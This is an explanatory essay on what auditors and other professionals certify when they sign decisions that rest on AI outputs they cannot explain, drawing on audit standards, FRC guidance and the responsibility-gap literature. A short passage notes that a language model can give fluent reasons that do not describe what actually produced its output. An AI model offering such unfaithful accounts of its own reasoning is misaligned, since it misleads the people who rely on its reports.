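# Signing for AI-recommended decisions that the signer cannot explain

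## What does a signature on a decision certify?

A sign-off is a formal endorsement of a decision or document by a named person or body, who becomes answerable for it. Auditors sign opinions on company accounts, radiologists sign reports on scans, lawyers sign court filings and engineers put their seals on drawings. The signer, or certifier, has nearly always depended on other people's work. AI systems now do some of that work, and often the certifier cannot reconstruct how the system reached its result.

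Suppose an engagement partner, the member of an audit firm who leads an audit and is responsible for the opinion, is about to sign. An AI tool read all of the client's several thousand customer contracts and picked a few dozen for the audit team to test. The team found nothing seriously wrong in those, but nobody on the team can explain why the tool picked them. If it passed over the contracts with serious problems, the clean results are weak evidence that the rest are sound.

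By signing, the partner could be telling investors that the accounts are right, or only that the firm carried out a proper audit, even if the accounts later prove wrong. A signature can also be a promise to answer for the opinion if someone challenges it. The unexplained tool affects these three assertions differently. The accounts may be right whichever contracts the team tested. Whether the audit was proper depends on whether the partner had good grounds for trusting the tool's selection of contracts. Anyone can promise to answer for an opinion, but the promise means little if the partner will have nothing to say when challenged.

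### Four signatures compared

An audit opinion makes a hedged claim about the result. The sample wording in *SAS 134 Auditors Report 2021*, from the US accounting firm BerryDunn, describes reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance that is neither absolute nor a guarantee. The claim about process is more specific. *AS 3101*, the reporting standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, requires the auditor to state that the work included examining evidence "on a test basis" and that the audit provides a reasonable basis for the opinion. The signature therefore does not guarantee that the numbers are correct. It also identifies who answers for the opinion. In US public-company audits the firm signs, as Withum's *The PCAOB Auditor's Report* notes. In the UK a named individual signs on the firm's behalf.

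A radiology report is mostly about the result: what the images show and what the radiologist thinks it means, often with an expression of doubt. It usually also includes a little about process, such as the scanning technique and any earlier scans used for comparison. The signature identifies whose reading it is and whom the referring doctor can call about it. When a trainee drafts the report in a US teaching hospital, the supervising radiologist also vouches for having looked at the images personally. That is a claim about process, and it can also be doubted when AI drafts the report.

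Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence and the legal arguments are not frivolous. The lawyer does not certify that the client deserves to win. The court can sanction a lawyer for a false certification. A brief that cites a case invented by an AI system is therefore defective even if its legal argument is sound, because a reasonable inquiry would have included looking up the case.

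Engineers come closest to vouching for the result, since the public takes a sealed drawing to mean that the structure will stand. But the licensing rules mainly concern the engineer's control over the work. In the United States, engineers may generally seal only work they prepared or directly supervised. A design produced by software the engineer cannot follow is hard to reconcile with that requirement, even if the design is safe.

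### Accountability, liability and reputation

All four signers undertake to answer for what they sign. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but he counts courts and professional associations among the forums, so his definition also fits licensed professionals fairly well. Because the consequences need only be possible, a regulator that questions an engagement partner and finds nothing wrong has still held the partner to account. A firm that describes its AI tools on its website is transparent, but this does not by itself make the firm accountable, because no particular forum has examined it.

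On this definition, the actor has to explain their conduct. For the partner, that means the decision to rely on the tool: what the firm knew about its errors, what else the team tested, and who checked that the tool had received all the contracts. A partner could answer those questions well without knowing why the tool preferred one contract to another. Not everyone in the profession would accept those answers as enough. CCAB's *Black Box Blues* (2026), a podcast summary from a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies, treats explainability as foundational to professional accountability and holds that "I don't know, the algorithm said so" is never an acceptable answer. That answer alone would also fail on Bovens's account, since it justifies nothing. The two positions differ over the partner who can defend the reliance in detail but cannot explain the output. In that case, much depends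 on what audit standards require an auditor to show.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it arises only when the conditions set by law are met. In a negligence claim, the main condition is usually that the professional fell short of the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a competent member of the profession. UK company law deliberately separates accountability from liability to pay, so an individual who signs an audit report by name does not take on civil liability merely by signing. It is also a crime to knowingly or recklessly include misleading matter in an audit report, but *Audit-related provisions*, from the English chartered accountants' institute, ICAEW, records the government's view that recklessness is a very demanding test. An auditor who personally knew that the risks were unreasonable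 would meet it. A partner who honestly misjudged an opaque tool might well have to explain that to a regulator, but would be most unlikely to have committed the crime.

Reputational damage is the loss of clients, referrals and standing. Bovens includes it among the informal consequences of accountability, and his example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by the publicity about her case. But reputation can also suffer where there is no forum. Clients who read one news story and move their business elsewhere never ask the professional for an explanation, and they may punish someone who did the work properly.

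### Why a certifier may be unable to explain an output

In one of CCAB's illustrative cases, a client's finance chief asks an engagement manager why the firm's AI platform flagged certain transactions as high risk. The manager can reply only that the AI identified them as anomalous. A manager could give that reply in several different situations, and what the firm should do next depends on which one it is in.

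The model may be opaque to everyone, including its developer. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) contrasts neural networks with older expert systems, whose rules a person could read and correct. A neural network stores what it learns across many numerical weights, not in a list of facts or rules. Users can test its outputs, but they cannot read what it has stored or, a greater problem for auditors, see what is missing. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of some networks, so Matthias's claim that their contents cannot be read now looks too strong in principle, but it still fairly describes the position of most people who have to sign.

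Sometimes somebody could explain the output, but the vendor will not let them. In another of CCAB's cases, an accountant who chairs a listed company's audit committee asks how an AI system reached key revenue and valuation figures. The finance team cites complexity and proprietary algorithms, and the external auditors cannot see inside the system either. CCAB advises the chair to withhold approval of the quarterly accounts until the explanations are satisfactory. Withholding approval makes sense when the obstacle is a trade secret, because pressure or a better contract may remove it, but it would achieve much less if the vendor does not understand the model.

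Sometimes an adequate explanation exists, but the signer lacks the expertise to follow it. An engagement partner may be unable to check a statistician's explanation of a model, just as they may be unable to check an actuary's explanation of a pension liability. The remedy in both cases is to bring in someone who can.

A certifier who has an explanation and understands it may still be unable to tell whether it is faithful, meaning that it states what produced the output. A language model can write a fluent paragraph on why a contract looked risky without describing anything that happened when it ranked the contract. The Accounting Today opinion column *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* proposes that auditors treat an AI system's reports about its own reliability like statements by the client's management, as claims to be audited rather than as independent evidence. The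 same caution seems right for the reasons a system gives for a particular output.

Most of these problems arose with human specialists before they arose with AI. Auditors relied on actuaries whose work they could not follow and on price data from firms that kept their methods private. Experienced people often cannot say what made them suspicious, and people also sincerely give reasons for a judgement that did not lead them to it. Matthias himself remarks that we cannot look into one another's heads, and that we use examinations and psychological tests to get round this. Responsibility also becomes hard to place when many people contribute to a decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and corporations produced this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning.

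The change is partly technical. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that opacity makes it harder for any individual to meet the usual conditions for blame, which are intention, foreseeability and control. The social change seems at least as important for a signer. An actuary whose method baffles the partner still has a qualification to lose, can be questioned at length, and signs the report, so the partner's sign-off rests on the actuary's. With an AI tool, the signer usually has only a contract with the vendor. The tool takes no effort to produce explanations and has no career to lose if they are false. An actuary's blind spot also affects only that actuary's clients, whereas a flaw in a widely sold tool can recur in every audit that uses it.

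### The responsibility gap

Matthias drew a drastic conclusion from opacity: for some of what learning machines do, nobody can justly bear responsibility. His argument runs as follows.

1. A person is justly responsible for something only if he or she has suitable control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. Responsibility for a machine therefore follows control. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, and by running it as specified the operator accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility falls on the manufacturer.
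3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. Often no expert can supervise it, because it has information the expert lacks, or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society will not give such machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the work.

It follows that in a growing class of cases no one has enough control to be responsible, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust. This is the responsibility gap. (The last premise is there to block the obvious escape, which is not to use the machines.)

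The argument fits professional sign-off less well than it fits the Mars rovers and adaptive lifts that Matthias had in mind. A developer can fix an audit tool's weights before release, so that it learns nothing during the engagement. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, since a frozen model can still be unpredictable to its users. The fourth premise fits auditing even less well. One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no senior pathologist. In a footnote, he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it, but dismisses the idea because the machine is meant for situations where no expert is available. In auditing an expert is available, because the law requires one. But the footnote treats verification and responsibility as a single task, whereas an audit partner can assume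 responsibility for the selection of contracts without being able to verify it.

Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's performance, arguing that a good average does not rule out error in a particular case. This objection should trouble auditors less, because an audit opinion has never been a guarantee, and auditors drew conclusions from testing only part of the evidence well before they had AI.

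The best-known reply to the responsibility gap is that a person can accept responsibility without controlling every step. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) proposed "blank check" responsibility. Someone of sufficiently high military or political standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do, even without a causal link to a particular act, and in return gets the prestige of the office. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons. They claim only that, if a state uses them, somebody can consent to be responsible. Licensed professionals make a similar bargain, gaining income and status in return for answering for work that others did.

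Still, blame normally requires fault, and people don't become at fault by saying they are willing to be blamed. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) avoids this difficulty by arguing that a person is answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. For example, a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck owes the family an account of what happened, though a short one may be enough. By that test, many people are answerable for harms involving AI where Matthias found no one, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users. Kiener concedes that most philosophers do not recognise this as a genuine form of moral responsibility. He argues that it best explains such cases, but does not claim that his argument is conclusive.

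It describes the engagement partner fairly well, since guarding against misstatement is the partner's job, but the driver's short answer would not satisfy an investor. The partner was paid for an informed judgement. If the partner said "the tool failed and I could not have known", an investor could ask why the partner relied on it. Consent determines who must answer that question but does not provide an answer, so a partner with no grounds for trusting the tool will have accepted responsibility for something indefensible.

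Whether a signer gathers such grounds beforehand depends partly on habits of mind. Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine output with too little challenge. In CCAB's first case, for example, junior auditors stop looking for anything the AI did not flag, and they write less down because they assume the automated workpapers cover it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice from a machine that one would have accepted from a person. An engagement partner prone to it might override the tool's recommendation and go back to testing the largest contracts out of habit, even where the tool's selection was better.

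## What must an auditor be able to show before signing an opinion that relies on AI?

An engagement partner must have enough good evidence to support the opinion before signing it. Neither international nor US auditing standards also require the partner to explain why an AI tool produced a particular output. They do require the firm to have grounds for letting staff use the tool, and the partner to direct and review the work. The evidence must support the team's conclusion, and an outside auditor must be able to follow the file. A partner can fail to meet any of these requirements even if the tool is accurate.

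Two bodies write most of the rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the UK and many other countries adopt, sometimes with changes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Most of the wording predates generative AI, so auditors have to work out how general phrases apply to it.

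Large audit firms are already bringing AI into their audits. KPMG (2026) announced in November that its system would automate parts of control testing and sample evaluation in US audits, with auditors reviewing the results. More than 125 US teams had used it by then, and the firm aims to use it in all its private-company audits in 2027. EY is building AI agents into a platform that its staff use on 160,000 engagements, and expects the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. These are the firms' own accounts of their products.

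### The firm approves the tool

ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on quality management, requires a firm to obtain and maintain appropriate technology for its audits. The explanatory material suggests that the firm might check, among other things, whether the input data are complete, the software operates as designed and the outputs serve their purpose. A firm may forbid staff to use a program until it has completed these checks.

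Checking whether software "operates as designed" means examining how it works, which suits conventional software better than a neural network. A reviewer can compare a depreciation calculator with its formula, but a neural network has no written rules to check, so the firm is mostly limited to checking its outputs.

The US counterpart is the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*. The board adopted it in 2024 for use from December 2025, but later postponed it by a year and kept the older interim standards in force meanwhile. The PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments in September, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve the board's standards, approved them on 2 November, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (Prickett, 2026) confirms that the effective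 date remains 15 December 2026.

The amendments mainly reduce the cost of compliance. They no longer require the largest firms to have outside oversight of their quality systems, they let firms choose the date of their annual evaluation, and they cut the retention period for quality control records from seven years to five. None of the changes the PCAOB lists concerns the provisions on technology.

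Under those provisions, a firm that buys a tool from a vendor should understand how the vendor develops and maintains it. The firm also needs policies to ensure that its technology has the necessary "capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability, and security". The list does not include explainability. The PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026), which gives staff views and does not bind firms, suggests that integrity and reliability may matter most for AI tools used on audits, because auditors will base decisions on the outputs.

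Under one of the amendments, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit now has to look for similar deficiencies in its other audits only if the first one led, or could have led, to inadequate evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. Suppose an AI contract-reading tool misses a type of side agreement. If the partner relied on the tool for evidence, the firm would probably have to search its other audits. If the team used the tool only to plan its work, the firm could more easily argue that other procedures made up for the error, and the same flaw might then go unexamined in other audits.

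The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), deals with opacity more directly. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, describes how firms can certify AI tools. It is written for firms' central technical teams and is not a standard. The FRC assumes that a firm will certify a tool for a particular use, so approval to summarise board minutes would not by itself cover a search for leases. The firm may examine the tool's inputs, its architecture and the logic of its components, as well as test its outputs.

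A firm will often be unable to inspect parts of an AI tool. The supplier of a language model may not share its training data, and the firm may have no access to the internal logic of a component it bought. The FRC says that neither obstacle inherently rules out the tool, though either may affect how much testing the firm should do. It also accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of faulty output if the audit as a whole would still be less risky with the AI procedure than with the alternatives. A firm that cannot see how a tool works therefore has a recognised way to justify using it, which is to collect more evidence of how well it performs.

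QC 1000 also requires a signature from the audit firm's chief executive, who is ultimately accountable for the firm's quality control system and must certify its annual report on that system to the PCAOB. The certification covers the system rather than any particular tool, but the system includes the firm's process for approving tools. Vien reports that the PCAOB's chair plans to focus inspections more on these systems and less on individual files. Inspectors would then put many of their questions about a widely used tool to the people best placed to answer them. However, this approach seems less likely to catch a partner who used a sound tool for a job the firm never approved it to do.

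### The partner directs and reviews

ISA 220, the IAASB's standard on managing quality in a single audit, makes the engagement partner responsible for the whole engagement. Before dating the report, the partner must determine that he or she was involved enough to judge whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. Its explanatory material warns against automation bias and relying too heavily on technology.

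A partner does not have to repeat the firm's tests of the tool. Under ISA 220, the team may ordinarily depend on the firm's policies unless its own knowledge, or information from the firm, suggests that they will not work for this client. If the firm tested the contract tool on typed English contracts and the client's archive consists of scanned Polish documents, the firm's approval gives the partner little support. The partner does not need to know how the tool reasons, but does need to know what the firm approved it for and where it performs badly, not just that it is on an approved list. QC 1000 similarly requires firms to have policies to ensure that partners understand the use of technology in obtaining and evaluating evidence.

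The partner also has to decide how closely someone should check the output. The FRC advises that reviewers should be competent to spot errors and should compare the output with their own understanding of the client. A reviewer may check a summary against the source document, or draw up their own list of audit risks and compare it with the tool's. Lighter review may be enough where the tool has performed well in tests and staff know how to use it.

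Omissions are harder to review. A reviewer can find a bad contract that the tool missed only by reading some of the contracts it did not select. That check works equally well whether or not anyone can explain the tool.

The FRC mentions explanation as one possible safeguard against misreading an output, such as mistaking a summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in them. To prevent this, a developer could make the tool display its chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes before its answer) and references to the information it considered. The references seem more useful, because an auditor can look up a cited clause and check whether it supports the output, even if the chain of thought doesn't faithfully explain the model's reasoning.

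*Vertrauen in KI setzt unabhängige Prüfung voraus*, a press release from the German auditors' institute (IDW) about its July 2026 practice guidance, states that AI can support auditors but replaces neither their critical attitude nor their final professional judgement. This does not settle how much the partner must understand. A partner who has read the output, thought about it and accepted it has made a final judgement, but may still have had poor grounds for it.

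### The output has to count as evidence

Both ISA 500 and the PCAOB's AS 1105 require "sufficient appropriate" audit evidence, which means there must be enough of it and it must be relevant and reliable. Neither standard contains a general requirement that auditors know how a tool works, though they may need some of that knowledge to judge whether its output is reliable.

An auditor can examine every item, draw a sample that represents the rest, or pick specific items for a reason, such as their size or risk. The tool picked specific items from the client's contracts. Under ISA 500, results from items chosen this way cannot be projected to the rest of the population and provide no evidence about it. AS 1105 also rules out projecting them. The partner therefore has clean results for a few dozen contracts that, taken alone, provide no evidence about the several thousand others.

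The partner could fill that gap with a random sample of the remaining contracts. If the team draws 60 at random and finds no problems, the partner can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the remaining contracts have problems that the test would have caught. (The chance of 60 clean results in a row when 5 per cent are bad is 0.95 to the power of 60, or a little under 5 per cent.) That may not be enough if a few very large contracts could distort the accounts, so the team would test those separately. The partner does not need to know why the tool selected one contract over another, because the tool served as a search aid and the evidence about the other contracts comes from the sample.

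Alternatively, the partner could treat the tool's reading of all the contracts as an audit procedure in its own right. If the tool did not flag a contract, that would count as evidence that the contract is sound. This use is more ambitious and depends heavily on how often the tool misses a bad contract. The FRC recognises that AI procedures may cover whole populations while giving less conclusive evidence about each item. It may be impossible to compare the strength of that evidence numerically with that of traditional testing, so the auditor has to use judgement. The firm's methodology must also not overstate what the output proves.

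The PCAOB has amended its evidence rules for data analysis by computer. The SEC approved the changes on 20 August 2024, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*, and they apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses criteria to select items for investigation must consider whether those items indicate misstatements, weaknesses in the client's controls, or a need to change the audit plan. The amendments also cover the reliability of electronic information that the client received from outside sources and gave to the auditor.

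Such criteria are easy to picture in an ordinary data search, such as every payment above $1 million posted at a weekend. With a trained model, the team may have chosen only the tool and the number of contracts to review. A partner could describe the criterion as "the 40 contracts with the highest risk scores", which is accurate, but an inspector would learn very little from it. The amendments do not make clear whether that description is enough. The safer course is to treat the score as a reason to look at a contract and to record what the team found in it.

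The international rules may also change. In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revisions to ISA 500 and to the standards on responding to risks and on analytical procedures. The proposals are not yet binding. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that they include a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure. That emphasis would help with AI, because the same risk score needs much less support when a team uses it to plan than when it replaces a test.

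### An outside auditor has to be able to follow the file

ISA 230 requires audit documentation that lets an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found, and what significant judgements it made. The PCAOB's AS 1215 has a similar requirement, and the file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

Neither standard requires the outside auditor to be able to rerun the tool and get the same answer. That may be impossible, since a language model can respond differently to the same prompt and the vendor may have replaced the model. But a file that records only "contracts selected by AI" would hardly allow anyone to understand the procedure. The partner would do better to keep the output and record the version of the tool, the contracts it received, the settings, the reasons for relying on it and what the team did next.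 The team can easily record most of this at the time, but would find it nearly impossible to reconstruct two years later.

Some of the record can be kept outside the audit file. In one of the FRC's examples, a firm uses AI to summarise board minutes. The team notes on the file that it used the tool to focus its reading, and how the output affected its further work and conclusions. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally, in line with the FRC's June 2025 guidance on AI in audit. This saves every team from filing the same test results, but an outsider reading the audit file sees only part of the case for trusting the tool.

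Auditors in the United States must keep audit files for seven years, but the amended QC 1000 requires them to keep quality control records for only five. If a firm stores its evidence about a tool only with its quality control records, it may no longer have that evidence if a dispute arises in the sixth year, even though the partner's conclusion is still on file. A firm can avoid this by keeping both sets of records for seven years.

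Firms should also be careful about documenting AI the way they document ordinary software. PCAOB staff accept that a "test of one" may be enough to show that an automated quality control worked, provided the firm has tested the general IT controls around it and found them effective. This makes sense for a program that checks staff shareholdings against a list of banned investments, because the program runs the same check every time. But a language model that summarised one contract correctly may leave out a clause in the next. The staff were writing about firms' internal controls, not AI audit procedures, so a firm that relied on a test of one for a language model would be going beyond what the staff said.

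### Do the rules for human specialists carry over?

When the audit team engages an actuary to value a pension liability, ISA 620 governs how the auditor may use the result. The PCAOB's AS 1210 has comparable rules for outside specialists engaged by the auditor. The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

The auditor does not have to be able to do the actuary's job. Under ISA 620, the auditor must:

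- evaluate whether the actuary is competent and objective enough for the task;
- understand the field well enough to set the task and judge whether the work is adequate;
- agree with the actuary on the scope of the work and on who does what;
- evaluate whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, and whether any significant methods, assumptions and source data are sound.

These rules don't apply directly to an AI tool. Both standards define the specialist as a person or organisation with expertise outside accounting and auditing. Software is not a person or organisation, and selecting contracts for testing is audit work. Firms therefore have to treat the tool as a technological resource under their quality rules. ISA 620 is still a useful comparison because it shows what the profession thought an auditor should know before relying on someone else's reasoning.

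The check on competence carries over well to AI tools. A firm can even test a tool on far more cases than it could an actuary, for example by giving it a thousand contracts with known answers. But good results are weaker evidence of how the tool will handle unusual cases. An actuary who has passed the professional examinations can probably handle an unusual pension scheme, or will recognise that it is unusual. A tool that reads standard contracts almost perfectly may fail on an odd one without giving any sign of it. The FRC advises testing diverse cases partly because opacity makes it hard to predict where a tool will perform less well.

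The objectivity check needs more adjustment to fit an AI tool. The tool has no financial stake in the client, but its vendor has products to sell and may also sell the client its accounting software. For an equivalent check, a firm has to look at the vendor's interests and at who can change the tool's settings.

The comparison between AI and a human specialist is weakest on methods and assumptions. An actuary can state the discount rate and mortality table behind a pension figure, and the auditor can compare both with published ones. The auditor can judge the choice of table without knowing what first led the actuary to it. A neural network that ranks contracts has no such list of assumptions for the auditor to check. If a human specialist refused to disclose the method behind an important figure, the auditor would have great difficulty meeting ISA 620. But the FRC would let a firm use an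 opaque AI component and consider testing it more.

That difference seems defensible for repetitive work. A firm can soon find out whether a tool missed clauses in a set of contracts, but the assumptions behind a pension estimate may take decades to prove right or wrong, so an auditor has little choice but to examine them. The difference is harder to defend when a tool gives a one-off judgement, such as that a troubled company will survive the coming year, because there may be few comparable cases to test it on. If the partner can neither test the tool nor inspect its assumptions, they lack the usual grounds for relying on someone else's work and would need to reach the conclusion from other evidence.

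### The ethics code and the other guidance

The ethics code for accountants comes closer than the auditing standards to requiring an explanation. Under the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), as revised with effect from December 2024, an accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. The factors to consider include whether the technology has been suitably tested, what controls surround its use, whether the inputs are appropriate, and whether the accountant can understand, use and explain the technology or can turn to an expert who can.

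The accountant should be able to explain the technology, which is different from explaining a single output. The partner might say that the tool is a language model that scores each contract for unusual terms, that the firm tested it on contracts from similar companies, and that it performs poorly on scanned pages. That is a fair explanation of the technology, even if the partner has no idea why contract 212 scored higher than contract 213. The code also treats the ability to explain as one factor among several rather than an absolute condition. Still, a partner who could not give even this general explanation, and knew nobody who could, would struggle to show that using the tool was appropriate.

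The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Binding? | What must the auditor or firm know about how the tool works? | Must anyone explain a particular output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 and ISA 220 | Yes, where adopted | Enough for the firm to judge the tool suitable and for the partner to use it properly | No express duty |
| QC 1000 | Yes, from 15 December 2026 | How a vendor develops and maintains its tool | No express duty |
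| IESBA code | Yes, where adopted | Ability to explain the technology is a factor | No express duty |
| PCAOB staff answers | No | The emphasis is on integrity and reliability | No |
| FRC guidance, March 2026 | No | Component logic where possible; otherwise the firm may need more testing | No, but explained outputs are one possible safeguard |

None of these goes as far as CCAB does. A partner whose only justification was the algorithm's output would not satisfy any of them. But the present standards do not prohibit all reliance on outputs that a partner cannot explain.

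Grant Thornton Malta reports that the more than 240 people the IAASB consulted at roundtables in 2025 considered ISQM 1 and ISA 220 a strong foundation but wanted practical help applying them to AI. In November 2026 the IAASB published the first of four guides, which covers what counts as an AI-enabled tool, the stages of its life, and how responsibility is divided between the firm and the engagement team. The guide is non-authoritative and adds no requirements. The guides on approving a tool before use and overseeing it during an audit are due in 2027, so a partner signing before then has to apply the general standards without them.

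### The officers who certify the accounts

Before the auditor signs, the company's chief executive and chief financial officer have already certified the figures. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires these officers of a public company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and the financial statements fairly present the company's position. Section 906 requires them to certify separately that the report complies with securities law and presents the information fairly.

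Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to estimate how much it will lose on its loans, and the finance chief cannot say why the estimate rose by $40 million this quarter. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the protection that the phrase "based on my knowledge" gives an officer who knows very little. Officers must also certify that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, that they designed those controls or supervised their design, and that they have evaluated whether the controls work. A finance chief who cannot explain the model therefore needs reasons to trust the controls around it, such as that independent staff validated the model, that its past estimates came close to the actual losses, and that nobody can change it without approval.

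If the bank has no such checks, the officers may also have to report their absence. They must tell the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies in internal control, and the failure to validate an important model could well be one. A finance chief who recognises the problem and certifies without disclosing it would have a much weaker defence than one who sincerely believed the controls were sound.

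The section 906 certificate omits the phrase about knowledge, but criminal liability still depends on what the officer knew. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. For a wilful false certification, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years. An honest mistake about an opaque model would not meet either test, but an officer who signed after seeing reports that the model was failing would be much more exposed.

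The company can insist on documentation when it negotiates with the vendor, or pick a simpler model. The auditor has to work with whatever the company bought, but does not have to accept the company's account of it. Under both ISA 540 and the PCAOB's AS 2501, which cover accounting estimates, the auditor can test how the company produced its estimate, develop an independent one, or look at events after the year end. Testing the company's process means evaluating its method, data and significant assumptions, which becomes very hard if the finance chief cannot describe them. The auditor can use the other two approaches without an explanation of the bank's model, by building a separate estimate from the loan data or checking how many borrowers have defaulted since the year end.

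An auditor's estimate is less independent if the auditor's tool and the bank's model have the same developer or learned from much the same data. Both may then miss the same weak loans, and close agreement between them would falsely reassure the officers and the partner. Before relying on that agreement, the partner would need to ask who developed each model and what data it learned from. The vendors can answer these questions even if nobody can explain the two estimates.

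## Can testing stand in for an explanation?

A partner who cannot explain why a tool picked one contract over another can still find out how often it picks the right ones. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that is enough. Most of their examples come from medicine and criminal justice, but the arguments also apply to auditing.

### The case for relying on results

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them, on the other hand, turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that where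 people understand the causes poorly, they should demand good evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma supported this view with a theory of knowledge in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Under their "computational reliabilism", a person may justifiably believe a result if the process behind it reliably produces true results, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability can come from verifying and validating the software, checking that its results hold up when conditions change, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on experts' knowledge of the field, all of which an audit firm could do.

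Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable result settles what to do. A doctor with good reason to believe a diagnosis still has to decide whether treatment is right for the patient. Similarly, a partner with good reason to believe a contract is low risk still has to decide whether the team has done enough work on revenue.

The comparison with drugs makes testing look somewhat more reassuring for AI than it is. A pharmacist dispenses the same molecule that was tested, and the trial measured whether patients got better. A vendor may change an AI model after the test, and tests of audit tools often measure only whether the tool agrees with labels that experts gave the same documents.

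### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people do not usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. She recommends interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that a person can follow how the inputs produce the result. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables, she argues, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data.

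Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but she reports that a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the inputs, about 73 per cent of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, so the judge has to allow for it separately without seeing how the score was calculated. A partner who learns that the client rewrote its sales terms in November has the same difficulty if the risk score is opaque, because the partner cannot tell whether the score already reflects the change.

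Rudin also rejects the common compromise of attaching a separate explanation to an opaque model, because the explanation cannot match the model in every case. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, describes how Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin mentions elsewhere pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe.

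A medical case gives her position stronger support. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending them home could have killed them. A neural network had predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. More testing on records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the pattern was correct in those records too.

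Rudin's argument is weaker for contracts. Her evidence comes mostly from tables of data, and she accepts that deep learning brought major gains in recognising images. She had not come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but she was writing before language models could read a contract competently. Three rules probably could not recognise an unusual refund right in unfamiliar wording.

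London seems right that a certifier can have good grounds for relying on an output without an explanation of it. But given Rudin's argument, it is reasonable to expect whoever chooses the tool to try a simpler model first, since a firm that never tried one cannot say that it needed an opaque model. If the firm tried a readable scoring sheet and found that it missed twice as many bad contracts as the opaque model, it could justify using the opaque model.

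### The FRC's contract-review example

The FRC's March 2026 guidance includes a worked example very close to the partner's case. An imaginary firm wants to test whether a client has recorded revenue correctly. Auditors often do this by testing a sample of contracts they consider risky, and the firm builds a tool to choose that sample better.

1. Software divides each contract into indexed passages, so that later steps can cite them.
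2. A language model follows a prewritten prompt to extract specified content. Some of this is an unambiguous sign of risk, such as a refund clause or a contract length above a set limit.
3. Other extracts need judgement, such as whether control of what the client is selling passes to the customer over time. The model evaluates these, using a separate prompt for each risk indicator.
4. An ordinary calculation combines the weighted indicators into a risk score for each contract.
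5. The auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold.

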